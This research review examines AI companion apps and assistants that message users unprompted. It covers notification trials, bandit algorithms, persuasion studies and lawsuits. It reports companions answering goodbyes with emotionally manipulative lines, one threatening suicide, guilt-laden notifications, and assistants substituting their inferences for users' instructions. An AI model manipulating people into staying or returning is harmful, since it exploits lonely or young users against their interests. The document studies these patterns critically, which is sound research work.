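The researchers annotated the recordings for several features, including "dark patterns", which they define as interfaces that steer choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense. In the later rounds, two people independently annotated each app. The team recorded 276 dark patterns across the five apps and disagreed about 23 of them. Many of the disagreements were about when ordinary marketing becomes manipulative, a question that philosophers also find difficult.

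All five apps used some version of "playing by appointment", a pattern from video games that gets people to return on a schedule. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users virtual currency for their first visit each day. The apps without daily rewards still nudged people to log in, for example with check-ins that expressed worry when the user had been away, or with notifications.

Linky and Paradot also gave users virtual currency for enabling notifications. This makes it less clear that these users consented to what they receive. Unlike someone who asks ChatGPT for a weekly report, they agreed to notifications without requesting a particular message, and they may have done so for the currency.

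The audit found "bad defaults" in all five apps, meaning settings that take the user's time or money or reduce their privacy unless changed. Its examples were notifications turned on, a paid chat model selected when free ones were available, and profiles set to public. The team made only five annotations of bad defaults in total, spread across these different settings, so the audit does not show that all five apps had notifications on by default.

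Linky, the extreme case, sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and stopping them involved at least four settings on two screens. Some of these may not have come from a model, because Linky also lets human users chat with one another, and the researchers often could not tell whether a person or an AI character had sent a message. The test account belonged to a man who had chosen to talk to women, which may have affected what it received, although sexual content appeared before the account had specified any preference. The count is good evidence of how heavily an app may use notifications, but it can't be used to estimate how often AI characters write first.

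Replika's character keeps a "diary" of what it supposedly did and thought while the user was gone. Rauh and colleagues thought some entries seemed to prime users to discuss certain topics and disclose more about themselves. Users see the diary only when they open the app, so it is not an outbound message, but it gives them something to respond to when they return.

The researchers also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it valued the friendship and would miss the user. The researchers stress that this was a single reply from one session, but it shows that a companion app can produce an emotional appeal without anyone trying to provoke one. Nomi's character may later be able to message users first.

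The audit's method limits what it can show about contact over time. The team always used a new account and made its observations in November 2025. The longest planned absence was 25 hours, which was long enough to detect a daily timer but too short for the app in the Wednesday example, which waits for two days of silence before sending a message. The paper does not report separately what each app sent after 4 hours and after 25 hours. The team also searched 13,984 Google Play reviews for users' accounts of the behaviours it had observed, but it did not test how users respond to the apps, so the audit does not measure whether the attempts to bring people back worked.

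Outside testers also have trouble telling whether a fixed rule or a model triggered a notification. Only the company's code or records could settle this, so the table leaves some entries open.

| Message | Who chose the occasion | Reason the message gives |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled task in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude | Usually the user | A job the user described |
| ChatGPT's Weekly finances update | OpenAI, after the user connects a financial account | The user's finances |
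| Gemini's Daily Brief | Google, every morning | Deadlines, tasks and long-term goals |
| Text from a ChatGPT dot | Unclear; the user sets the goal and turns on texting | An update that may be relevant |
| Claude Tag's reply when nobody has addressed it | The model | An answer or a piece of work the team could use |
| Project Omni follow-up (in testing, July 2025) | Unclear; Meta's rules determined who was eligible | An interest from an earlier chat |
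| Linky notification | Unclear; the sender may be a character or another user | Mostly sexual or flirtatious interest |
| Nudges from Replika, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi | Unclear; a fixed rule or the model | Varies; includes daily rewards and worry about the user's absence |

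## Do unprompted messages bring people back and change what they do?

When a companion app messages an absent user and the user replies, the message may not be what brought them back, because some people would have opened the app that evening anyway. The reply rates that Ikeda and Ishikawa report for Lita therefore don't show how many users came back because of a message. To measure a message's effect, researchers also need to know what users do at similar moments when the app sends nothing.

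### Sending and withholding at random

A micro-randomised trial provides that comparison. Researchers choose decision points, such as eight o'clock every evening, and at each one the software randomly sends or withholds a message. The researchers then measure something that happens soon afterwards, such as whether the person opens the app within an hour. Because the software randomises at every decision point, rather than once per person as in an ordinary trial, the same person contributes moments with and without a message.

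*MRT FOR DEVELOPING DIGITAL INTERVENTIONS* (2021), a guide to the method, defines the effect of a message at decision point t. In simplified notation, the definition is

β(t) = E[Y₁(t) − Y₀(t) | I(t) = 1]

Y₁(t) is the outcome shortly after t if the software sends the message, and Y₀(t) is the outcome if it doesn't. E is the average, and the condition I(t) = 1 limits it to moments when a message would be appropriate, so a trial of walking suggestions leaves out moments when the person is driving. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person at the same moment, but because the software randomizes whether to send the message, researchers can estimate β(t) by subtracting the average outcome when messages were withheld from the average when they were sent.

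The result depends on how many other messages people get. If an app sends four messages a day, users may be so tired of them that another has almost no effect, while the same message might work well in an app that sends one every other day. The formula also covers only what happens soon after t, so a trial that measures the next hour can't show whether a month of messages changes someone's habits.

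### Opening the app and changing behaviour

Most of the trials come from health apps. In *To Prompt or Not to Prompt?* (2018), Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues followed 1,255 users of JOOL, a workplace well-being app, for 89 days. At randomly selected times, the app had a 50% chance of sending a tailored health tip. A tip made users 3.9% more likely to record their habits and feelings in the app within 24 hours (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 8%). This increase is relative, so if 50 out of 100 users would have made an entry anyway, a tip would add about two more.

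*How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect with Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. At eight every evening for 30 days, the app chose at random whether to notify each of 349 new users, with a 60% chance of a notification. Users opened the app within the hour on about 13% of evenings with a notification and 3.6% of evenings without one. After statistical adjustment, a notification made opening the app 3.5 times as likely. The wording hardly mattered, since a standard request to fill in the drinks diary did as well as a set of 30 new messages.

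Over 24 hours, the ratio fell to 1.26. Notifications added about nine visits per hundred evenings in the first hour but only about seven over 24 hours, so some of the prompted visits replaced ones that people would have made later. Measuring only the first hour can therefore overstate a message's effect.

Bell's team also sent some users a notification every day and others none. The median user without notifications stopped using the app after 7 days, compared with 11 days for those who got them daily. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). The team had planned for 2,000 participants but randomised only 598, so the trial was too small to show whether notifications keep people using the app for longer.

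HeartSteps tested whether messages change what people do away from the screen. Five times a day for 42 days, its software randomly either sent each of 37 sedentary adults a suggestion to move or sent nothing. On average, a suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by about 14%, although the confidence interval just included zero (p = 0.06). Suggestions to take a walk added about 59 steps, while suggestions to stretch or move briefly had no detectable effect. The estimated increase fell from 66% on the first day to 16% halfway through the study, and the fitted trend reaches zero after about four weeks.

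A larger trial measured both app use and behaviour. In *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026) studied 287 people with high blood pressure for six months, with 187,517 decision points. Notifications about diet nearly doubled app use within the hour and more than doubled searches for low-salt foods. But people did not record more low-salt choices over the next 24 hours, and notifications about exercise did not increase their steps. The app-use results are exploratory because the researchers added those measures after planning the trial. The wider programme, which combined notifications with goal-setting in the app, did reduce salt intake and increase activity compared with a control group, so the notifications could still have a slower effect.

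Someone who returns to a companion app, unlike someone who returns to a salt tracker, may start a conversation with the model. Even if the notification itself doesn't change what the user does, it gives the model another chance to influence them.

### Messages written by language models

Large companies can detect very small effects because they have so many users. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes push notifications and another model selects the versions users are likely to prefer. In a live test, clicks on the rewritten notifications rose by 14.08%, but the number of daily users rose by only 0.067%. So most of the extra clicks probably came from people who would have used the app that day anyway. The gain in daily users was larger, just under 0.2%, among people who used the app rarely or moderately.

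*HGenPush* (2026) reports a similar gap on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, after a change to how the app chose videos to recommend in notifications. Clicks rose by 0.998% and daily users by 0.126%. For an app with 100 million daily users, even *PushGen*'s 0.067% would mean 67,000 more people a day. Both tests compared a new notification system with an existing one, so they measure the benefit of better notifications. The effect of sending notifications compared with sending none could be much larger.

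*Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (2025) describes an experiment by the online marketplace Mercari on over a million users who had recently stopped opening its app. Mercari randomly assigned them to get emails with titles written by a language model or titles from a fixed template. Since everyone got an email, the experiment can show which titles work better but not whether being contacted brings people back.

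Tailoring a single message to its recipient may help less than expected. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, asked 90 people to recall five moments from the past week and rate exercise messages that a model wrote for those moments. Giving the model a person's personality scores did not detectably improve the ratings of individual messages. However, people who saw a higher share of personality-based messages rated the messages as more personal and appropriate overall. That share varied partly because the model decided whether to send a message for each moment, and did so in 2,345 of 3,600 cases. The researchers did not assign the shares at random, so other differences between the people or moments may explain the better ratings. Participants also did not receive the messages in daily life.

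### How an algorithm learns what to send

A bandit algorithm keeps experimenting and uses each result immediately, whereas a trial estimates an effect and then ends. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines has to divide plays between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In a notification system, each possible message is like one of the machines, and the payout is whatever the company wants the user to do.

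Yancey and Settles (2020), in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, describe the system that chose daily reminders for the language-learning app Duolingo. It works as follows:

1. The software lists the messages that suit the user. A message about a streak of daily lessons, for example, suits only someone who has a streak.
2. It scores each message from past results: s = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / μ⁻. Here μ⁺ is the rate at which users did a lesson after getting this message, and μ⁻ is the rate when this message was available but the software sent a different one.
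3. It lowers the score if the user has seen the message recently: s* = s − γ · 0.5^(d/h). Here d is the number of days since the user last got it, γ is the size of the penalty, and h is the number of days the penalty takes to halve.
4. It picks a message at random, giving higher scores a better chance.
5. It records whether the user does a lesson and updates the scores.

Suppose 12% of users do a lesson after message A, compared with 10% when A was available but the software sent something else. A's score is (12 − 10) / 10 = 0.20. If a user got A yesterday and the penalty is 0.15, A's score for that user drops to 0.05. Message B, with a score of 0.10 and no penalty, is now the more likely choice. After a few weeks the penalty on A has mostly worn off, and A is again the more likely choice.

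The comparison in step 2 matters because people with long streaks tend to practise anyway, so a simple success rate would make a message about streaks look effective even if it did nothing. The random choice in step 4 keeps the software testing messages that have done badly so far. Compared with a strong baseline, the algorithm increased Duolingo's daily active users by 0.5% and its retention of new users by 2%.

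Duolingo's algorithm chose the content of the reminder. An algorithm can also learn when to send a message if sending nothing is one of its options and it takes account of circumstances such as the time of day. The algorithm in the second version of HeartSteps does this, choosing at each of five daily times whether to send a suggestion. Researchers have also combined bandits with language models. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), the software randomly chose each day among five ways of producing a motivational message, including a bandit, a language model and a combination of the two. Participants got a message every day under every method, so this study also didn't compare sending a message with sending none.

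A bandit algorithm has no information about why a message works. If its reward is a reply, and messages that play on guilt get the most replies, it will send more of them, even if nobody at the company wanted a manipulative app. Whether it manipulates people depends on which messages it can choose from and how its reward is defined.

### Keeping people who say goodbye

The best-known experiments on companion apps are about the end of a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In each of three sets of conversations, about 12% to 23% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

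The researchers then tested six popular apps. On each app, GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. They judged 59% of replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, or 374 of 1,000 (37.4%) across the five apps. They found none on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness. The manipulative replies came after only a few messages with a simulated stranger, so they did not require a long relationship.

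The team tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

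| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average further messages | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye (worded differently in the two experiments) | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
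| Objects that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five lines kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The hint worked best and did not make people more inclined to quit the app, probably because it doesn't look much like pressure. A company that relied on complaints to find manipulative messages could easily miss it.

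Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led people to answer several of the other lines with short retorts. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that guilt may need a closer relationship than a single chat can create. In another experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, but that is weak evidence about relationships that have lasted for months.

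These experiments measure how long a reply delays someone's exit, not whether a message brings someone back after they leave. The participants were still looking at the chat, and many answered out of politeness. Researchers coded chats from people who sent at least one more message after a manipulative line, and about three quarters of those people repeated that they wanted to leave. The experiments can't show whether the same line would be more or less effective as a notification on a phone's lock screen. It might be much less effective, because an absent user can ignore it without having to end a conversation, or it might be more effective if the user is lonely that evening and has nothing else to do.

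Interviews give some evidence about longer relationships. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, spoke to 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. The companions kept asking follow-up questions, even when a conversation had reached a natural end. One told a student leaving for school that it wanted to hear that night how his day had gone, which gave him a reason to come back. Another user said her companion threatened to kill itself when she tried to end the relationship. She said this scared her, although she knew it wasn't a real person.

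One participant in Chen and Hiniker's interviews was visiting her boyfriend in another city when her companion sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with someone else and claiming, "I could be better." She disliked the messages. Another participant suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but she still felt that the companion might need her company and that she was responsible for it. Chen and Hiniker recruited through social media and contacted some people who had posted about their relationships, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are. They also can't show what the participants would have done without the messages.

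None of these studies randomly withheld a companion app's outbound messages, though a public trial that did so may exist. De Freitas and colleagues randomised the reply to a farewell, Chen and Hiniker did not run an experiment, and a model's judgment determined when Lita sent messages. The trials of health and video apps are the nearest substitute, but they could underestimate the effect on people who are attached to a companion, or overestimate it for people who have grown tired of one.

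### Fading, muting and backfiring

Messages can lose their effect as people get used to them, which researchers call habituation. HeartSteps shows this most clearly. Bell and colleagues detected no significant decline over 30 days, and Bidargaddi and colleagues detected none over about 12 weeks, though Bell's study had too few participants to rule out a gradual decline. People may also keep opening an app for longer than they keep getting up for a walk, because it takes less effort.

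A message also can't work if nobody sees it. While preparing HeartSteps, the researchers found that people missed about one suggestion a day because their phones were in a bag or a coat pocket. Notifications were off for 62% of the 3,300 people who had JOOL on their phones, and Bidargaddi's team excluded them from the trial. The 3.9% effect therefore applies only to the minority who had notifications on, and the effect across all users would be smaller.

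JOOL's developers worried that too many messages would lead people to mute or delete the app, so they sent fewer to people who had been inactive longer. Someone inactive for two to nine days could get a message every two days or so, while someone inactive for over a month had to wait about 15 days. This is the reverse of a silence threshold. The trial did not test whether the rule kept anyone from leaving, but the rule shows that a company can have a commercial reason to send fewer messages.

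People can also be less willing to accept help they didn't ask for. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, ran two experiments, with 761 and 571 participants, in which people imagined getting help from an AI with a task at work. When the AI stepped in unasked, they felt a greater threat to their sense of competence and were less willing to accept the help than when they had requested it. Whether the AI offered help or just provided it made no significant difference. But these scenarios were imagined and about work, and a message like "thinking of you" doesn't imply that the user is bad at anything. People may still find such a message intrusive, but probably for other reasons.

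A study with real messages found a different kind of backfire. In *Fitting the Message to the Moment* (Rao, Taj and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 adapted stress-management exercises to the calendars of eight students for a week. The students responded at 44% of the events, and one complained of "unsolicited advice". Some tuned out messages that seemed generic or repetitive. Another student had felt only excited about an event until a message asked whether she was excited, anxious or both, and then she began to wonder whether she was anxious. With eight students and no control group, the study can't show how often this happens. But it suggests that a message can affect someone's feelings without persuading them of anything, and that counting replies would miss the effect.

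Daily conversations with a companion chatbot don't necessarily create a habit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group (22%) said they had used it again, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) in the word-game group. The trial did not test outbound messages, so it can't show whether a few notifications would have brought more of the chatbot users back.

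## How can repeated contact build influence that one conversation cannot?

Most experiments on persuasion by AI consist of one conversation followed by a questionnaire. A product that can message people after they leave can also influence them by starting more conversations, choosing when they happen and what they are about, and learning which approaches people answer.

### Frequency, timing, topic and learning

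How often an AI reaches someone may matter more than how persuasive it is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out that exposure to digital content varies far more from person to person than the persuasiveness of each item does. Conversations in their experiments had a median length of 14 minutes. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and persuasion rose with the number of claims. They say such conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid study. An unprompted message is one way to start such a conversation, which has room for far more argument than a notification.

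Timing matters because persuasion fades. In one of the experiments, an AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and they gave 21 percentage points more of it than a control group. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, the effect was no longer detectable. Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister is going to see her on Saturday. A chatbot that only answers can affect that meeting if she happens to open it beforehand, while an app that writes on Friday evening can raise the subject when it will have the most effect. But companion users interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) described accurate but badly timed reminders, and they objected when a companion returned to experiences they considered resolved.

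The best evidence on choice of topic comes from a trial with about 2,000 British adults. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or government policy with an AI every weekday for four weeks. People in the emotional group came to rely on the AI more: they more often acted on what it told them or wished they could consult it between sessions. The gap in reliance between the groups grew from 7 points on a 100-point scale in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Participants picked each day's subject from a menu, but an unprompted message such as "Are you two talking again?" sets an emotional subject before the user can choose one.

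Emotional topics don't always increase attachment, though. In a trial by MIT and OpenAI, people given a personal topic each day ended up slightly less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people who could talk about anything (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*).

Learning which approaches work is the least studied of the four, and the nearest evidence concerns memory. Kirk's team gave half of their participants a model that remembered earlier conversations, which made no difference to how much people liked it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), which reports a five-day Google DeepMind trial, found that memory did not make people feel closer to the model, although they disclosed more to a model with memory as the days passed. But remembering facts about a user is different from learning what that user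 responds to. A companion app might gain little from knowing the name of a user's sister, but a great deal from learning that the user ignores jokes and always answers a message that sounds hurt. A bandit algorithm could learn this from the user's replies alone.

Shared history can also change what people do without changing their minds. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Wei Yang (2026) studied assistants that prioritized what they had inferred about a user from earlier exchanges over the user's current instruction. In an experiment with 360 people, some received a letter that suspended an arrangement when the instruction had been to cancel it, and 75% of them sent it. Eleven of those who sent it said they still wanted to cancel. The experiment did not vary the amount of history, so it doesn't show that a longer relationship makes people more likely to accept a substitute.

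### How long one conversation lasts

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that nearly all experiments measured opinions straight after the conversation, so they did not test whether persuasion by AI lasted. The best-known exception was an experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which GPT-4 argued people out of conspiracy theories. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), the effect had not significantly diminished two months later.

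Political opinions seem to drift back faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again after five to ten months. AI had moved these people's opinions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale immediately after the conversation, but 1.9 points, or about 14% of the effect, remained at the follow-up. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

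Changes in moral judgement have lasted better, at least for two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were and then discuss some of them with a chatbot that secretly argued for a stricter or more lenient view. Ratings moved in the intended direction and had not moved back after 14 to 16 days. The sample was small, and the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway when people repeat a questionnaire. The researchers report that extra analyses rule out this drift as the explanation.

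Two larger follow-ups suggest the same thing. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested a model that favoured moral rules and one that favoured good consequences. After two weeks, the effect of the rule-favouring model had partly faded, while the effect of the other had not declined significantly. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested, with 400 participants, whether a conversation with an AI could make people more willing to admit that they might be wrong. The effect was just as large 14 days later.

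A conversation's effect can fade by more than half in a month or barely fade in two, depending on the topic. These studies measured persuasion in general, and most of the persuasion relied on arguments and information. Some of that information was false, and in Hackenburg's experiments inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. It is unknown whether a change produced by guilt or flattery lasts as long.

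### Trials over several weeks

Longer trials can show the effects of repeated conversations, but the researchers had to get people to come back. In the trials below, they used payment, instructions and reminders, where a product uses outbound messages.

One trial compared a companion chatbot with word games. Another, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) appears to draw on the same trial as Fang and colleagues, and it adds that participants received daily reminders.

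| Trial | Schedule | What brought people back | Main result over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Every weekday for four weeks | £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing weeks | People liked friendly models less but missed them more |
| Fang and colleagues | Daily for 28 days | Instructions and daily reminders | Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent |
| *Tailored to you* | Daily for five days | $20 an hour, a $4 bonus and three reminders per session | Closeness and willingness to take advice rose |
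| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 12 sessions in three weeks | A platform that pays people to take part in research | Time with other people felt less satisfying |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Daily for 21 days | $110 for completing the study | No overall effect on social health |

Kirk's trial is the most informative because the researchers varied the model's behaviour precisely. They made five versions of the same model, from cold and formal to actively relationship-seeking, using a steering vector, which is a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken one trait. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness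 at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

The researchers found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, while 45% came to both like and want it more. The average therefore hides that liking fell for some people and rose for others. The first pattern is awkward for a company that can send messages, because a user who misses a companion may answer it even after the conversations have stopped being enjoyable.

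One study compared people who talked to AI models over four weeks with a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single session. After four weeks, people who had talked to relationship-seeking models were about 5 points more inclined than those with colder models to believe that AI is really conscious, and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Neither difference was statistically significant in the single-session group. But the researchers questioned the first group straight after its last conversation and the second about a month after its only one, so a single conversation may have had the same effect, which then faded. The comparison shows that repeated contact can sustain an effect, but it leaves open whether the effect grows.

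In *Tailored to you*, closeness rose with every version of the model, but no group went without AI, so some of the rise could come from people getting used to the task or the questions. The researchers also changed the model's instructions after a pilot in which it sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations. A product without those changes might have stronger effects.

In the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. This doesn't show that the extra time caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, and lonely people may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

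*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports that emotional support from AI was better than the alternative only for people who chose it, but that it shifted preferences about where to seek support even among people who hadn't. Someone who never meant to confide in a companion app could be affected in the same way if its messages kept starting such conversations.

None of these trials measured whether repeated conversations keep pushing a particular belief further. Hackenburg's team lists this as a question for future research, and *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) argues that changing a strongly held view may take many interactions over a long period. The closest design is *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), in which Italian adults discussed the same topic with the same model once a week for four weeks. The model had hidden instructions to "never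 allow the user to change the subject". The paper presents the data without analysing whether opinions kept moving, and the study had no comparison group. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four conversations, so those who finished may have been unusually willing to listen.

### An illustration of return

A simple calculation shows how much a limit on messages could matter. Suppose that each message has a 4% chance of bringing back someone who would otherwise have stayed away, and that the chance is the same every time, whatever happened before. The 4% is invented for the example. The chance that at least one of n messages works is

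1 − 0.96ⁿ

If each message has an independent 4% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 4% with one message and about 71% with 30. A rule that allows a single follow-up, like the one Meta described for Project Omni, would therefore greatly reduce that chance without any change to the model or the wording.

The 71% figure assumes every message is an independent try with the same odds, which is unrealistic. People get used to messages, as the HeartSteps trial found with its walking suggestions. If each message were 10% less likely to work than the one before, 30 messages would bring back about 32% of people. People also mute apps, and if everyone did so after the fifth message, the 71% would fall to about 18%.

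Differences between people matter even more. Suppose one user in ten has a 40% chance of responding to each message and the other nine never respond. The average response rate is still 4% per message, but after 30 messages practically all of the responsive users have come back, which is only 10% of all users. Real users probably fall between this case and one in which everybody is alike. In Fang's trial, the lightest user averaged about one minute a day and the heaviest nearly 28, with most people near the low end. Those figures measure how long people talk rather than whether they answer messages, but they suggest that an average response rate describes few actual users.

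In all of these versions, one message brings back 4% of people. A strict limit therefore helps most if users are similar and don't tire of messages, and helps less if a few users account for most of the responses.

### An illustration of build-up

The second calculation concerns what happens to people who do return. Suppose that each session moves a belief by 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that the effect halves every 14 days. Let r be the share of the effect that survives the gap between sessions. For a gap of g days,

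r = 0.5^(g/14)

Just after a session, the total effect L consists of the new 3 points plus what survives of the old total. Eventually the amount lost in each gap equals the amount that each session adds, and L stops changing:

L = 3 + rL, so L = 3 / (1 − r)

The table gives this level for three gaps and also shows two variations. In the first variation, the effect halves every 22 days. In the second, the person starts 60 points from the view the AI is pushing, and each session closes 5% of the remaining distance. The first session still moves the belief 3 points, but later sessions move it less.

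| Gap between sessions | Share surviving (r) | Level just after a session | With a 22-day half-life | With a 60-point ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 0.25 | 4 points | 5 points | 4 points |
| 7 days | 0.71 | 10 points | 15 points | 9 points |
| 2 days | 0.91 | 32 points | 49 points | 21 points |

If someone talks to the AI every four weeks, the total effect never gets much larger than that of one conversation, because most of it fades before the next. With two days between sessions, very little fades, and the effects of equally weak conversations add up to a large change. But with a 14-day half-life, the total takes about six and a half weeks to reach 90% of its final level, whatever the gap between sessions. A 28-day trial would capture about three quarters of the final level, and a five-day trial just over a fifth.

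The **half-life** is the assumption with the most evidence, and 14 days looks short. If 36% to 42% of an effect survives a month, the half-life is about 20 to 24 days, which is why the table includes 22. The studies of moral judgement and conspiracy beliefs suggest that effects fade even more slowly.

A constant half-life also fits the longest follow-up poorly. With a half-life of 22 days, less than 1% of an effect would remain after five months, but Hackenburg's team found about 14% remaining after five to ten months. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an effect fades quickly at first and then much more slowly. If a tenth of each session's effect never faded, every session would add 0.3 points permanently, and the total effect would keep rising until something other than forgetting limited it.

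The assumed effect of three points per session is small compared with the 12.9 points that Hackenburg's team measured, but that team studied long conversations in which an AI tried hard to persuade. A user who answers a check-in with "yes, all fine" may not be influenced at all. The assumption that the twentieth session has as much effect as the first is harder to defend.

Several findings suggest that influence wouldn't keep growing with every session. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people changed their positions less and less as a single conversation went on, and from about the twenty-first turn they mostly kept the same position. If each session in the example moved the belief 10% less than the one before, with two days between sessions, the total would peak at about 12 points after ten sessions and then decline. The scale also limits the total, since nobody can move past its end.

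People may also learn to resist. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested models that argued for right or wrong answers to a series of questions. As the questions went on, people followed the deceptive model less often but followed the truthful one about as often as before. People who had resisted the deceptive model once were also less likely to follow it later. If this carries over to companions, deception that users can detect should lose its influence faster than honest advice. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before a conversation also gave some protection. A companion can also lose influence by forgetting what a user has told it. A participant in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) stopped trying to build a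 relationship with an AI after it forgot her cat's name, and from then on used it only for speaking practice.

Other evidence points towards growing influence. In *Tailored to you*, people became slightly more willing to take the model's advice with each session. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who spent a month checking news with an AI. Agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% of their conversational behaviour, while independent reasoning stayed at around 7%. People may agree more because the AI is usually right, so this isn't evidence of manipulation, but it does suggest that people don't always become more resistant to an AI's views as they get used to talking to it.

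Even a large change in belief might not affect what a person does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared many combinations of models and strategies, and the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. The 32 points in the table therefore can't be read as a 32-point change in behaviour.

The build-up calculation treats the gap between conversations as an input, but in a product the gap depends on how often messages bring people back. Suppose an app writes every day, and conversations happen only when the user responds. If everyone has a 4% chance of responding, conversations are 25 days apart on average, and the belief settles at about 5 points, allowing for irregular gaps. With the unequal users from the earlier example, nine people in ten are not affected. The tenth returns about every two and a half days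 and settles at about 27 points. The average across all users is under 3 points, which is less than a single conversation with each of them would produce.

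## What do lawsuits, reporting and new laws show?

A court can order a company to hand over evidence that outside researchers can't get, such as its notification rules, logs and internal tests. But a lawsuit begins with a complaint, which is one side's account, and none of the companion-app cases below has reached trial. Most of them concern Character.AI, an app on which people talk to characters created by the company or other users. The complaints describe at length what the characters wrote to children, but contain very little about whether the company or its characters contacted the children first.

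### An email from a character

The clearest example of an unprompted message to a child's account comes from journalists. In December 2024 the technology news site Futurism reported that Character.AI hosted many characters based on real school shooters and their victims, and that minors could talk to them. For that investigation, its reporters registered an account as a 14-year-old and chatted briefly with a character called Vladislav Ribnikar, the name of a primary school in Belgrade where a 13-year-old killed nine students and a security guard in 2023.

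Weeks later, the address for that account received an email with the subject line "Vladislav Ribnikar sent you a message." A blue button opened a role-play that put the user in the school's eighth grade and listed some classmates by first name. The first name was the killer's, Kosta, and the others were those of eight girls he had killed.

The account had been quiet for weeks, and the subject line named the character as the sender, so the email looks like an attempt to bring the user back. But a language model may not have written any of it. According to the complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), the person who creates a Character.AI character can write its greeting, a fixed text that opens each new chat. The role-play reads like such a greeting. If it was one, another user wrote the words, and Character.AI's software chose only who received them and when.

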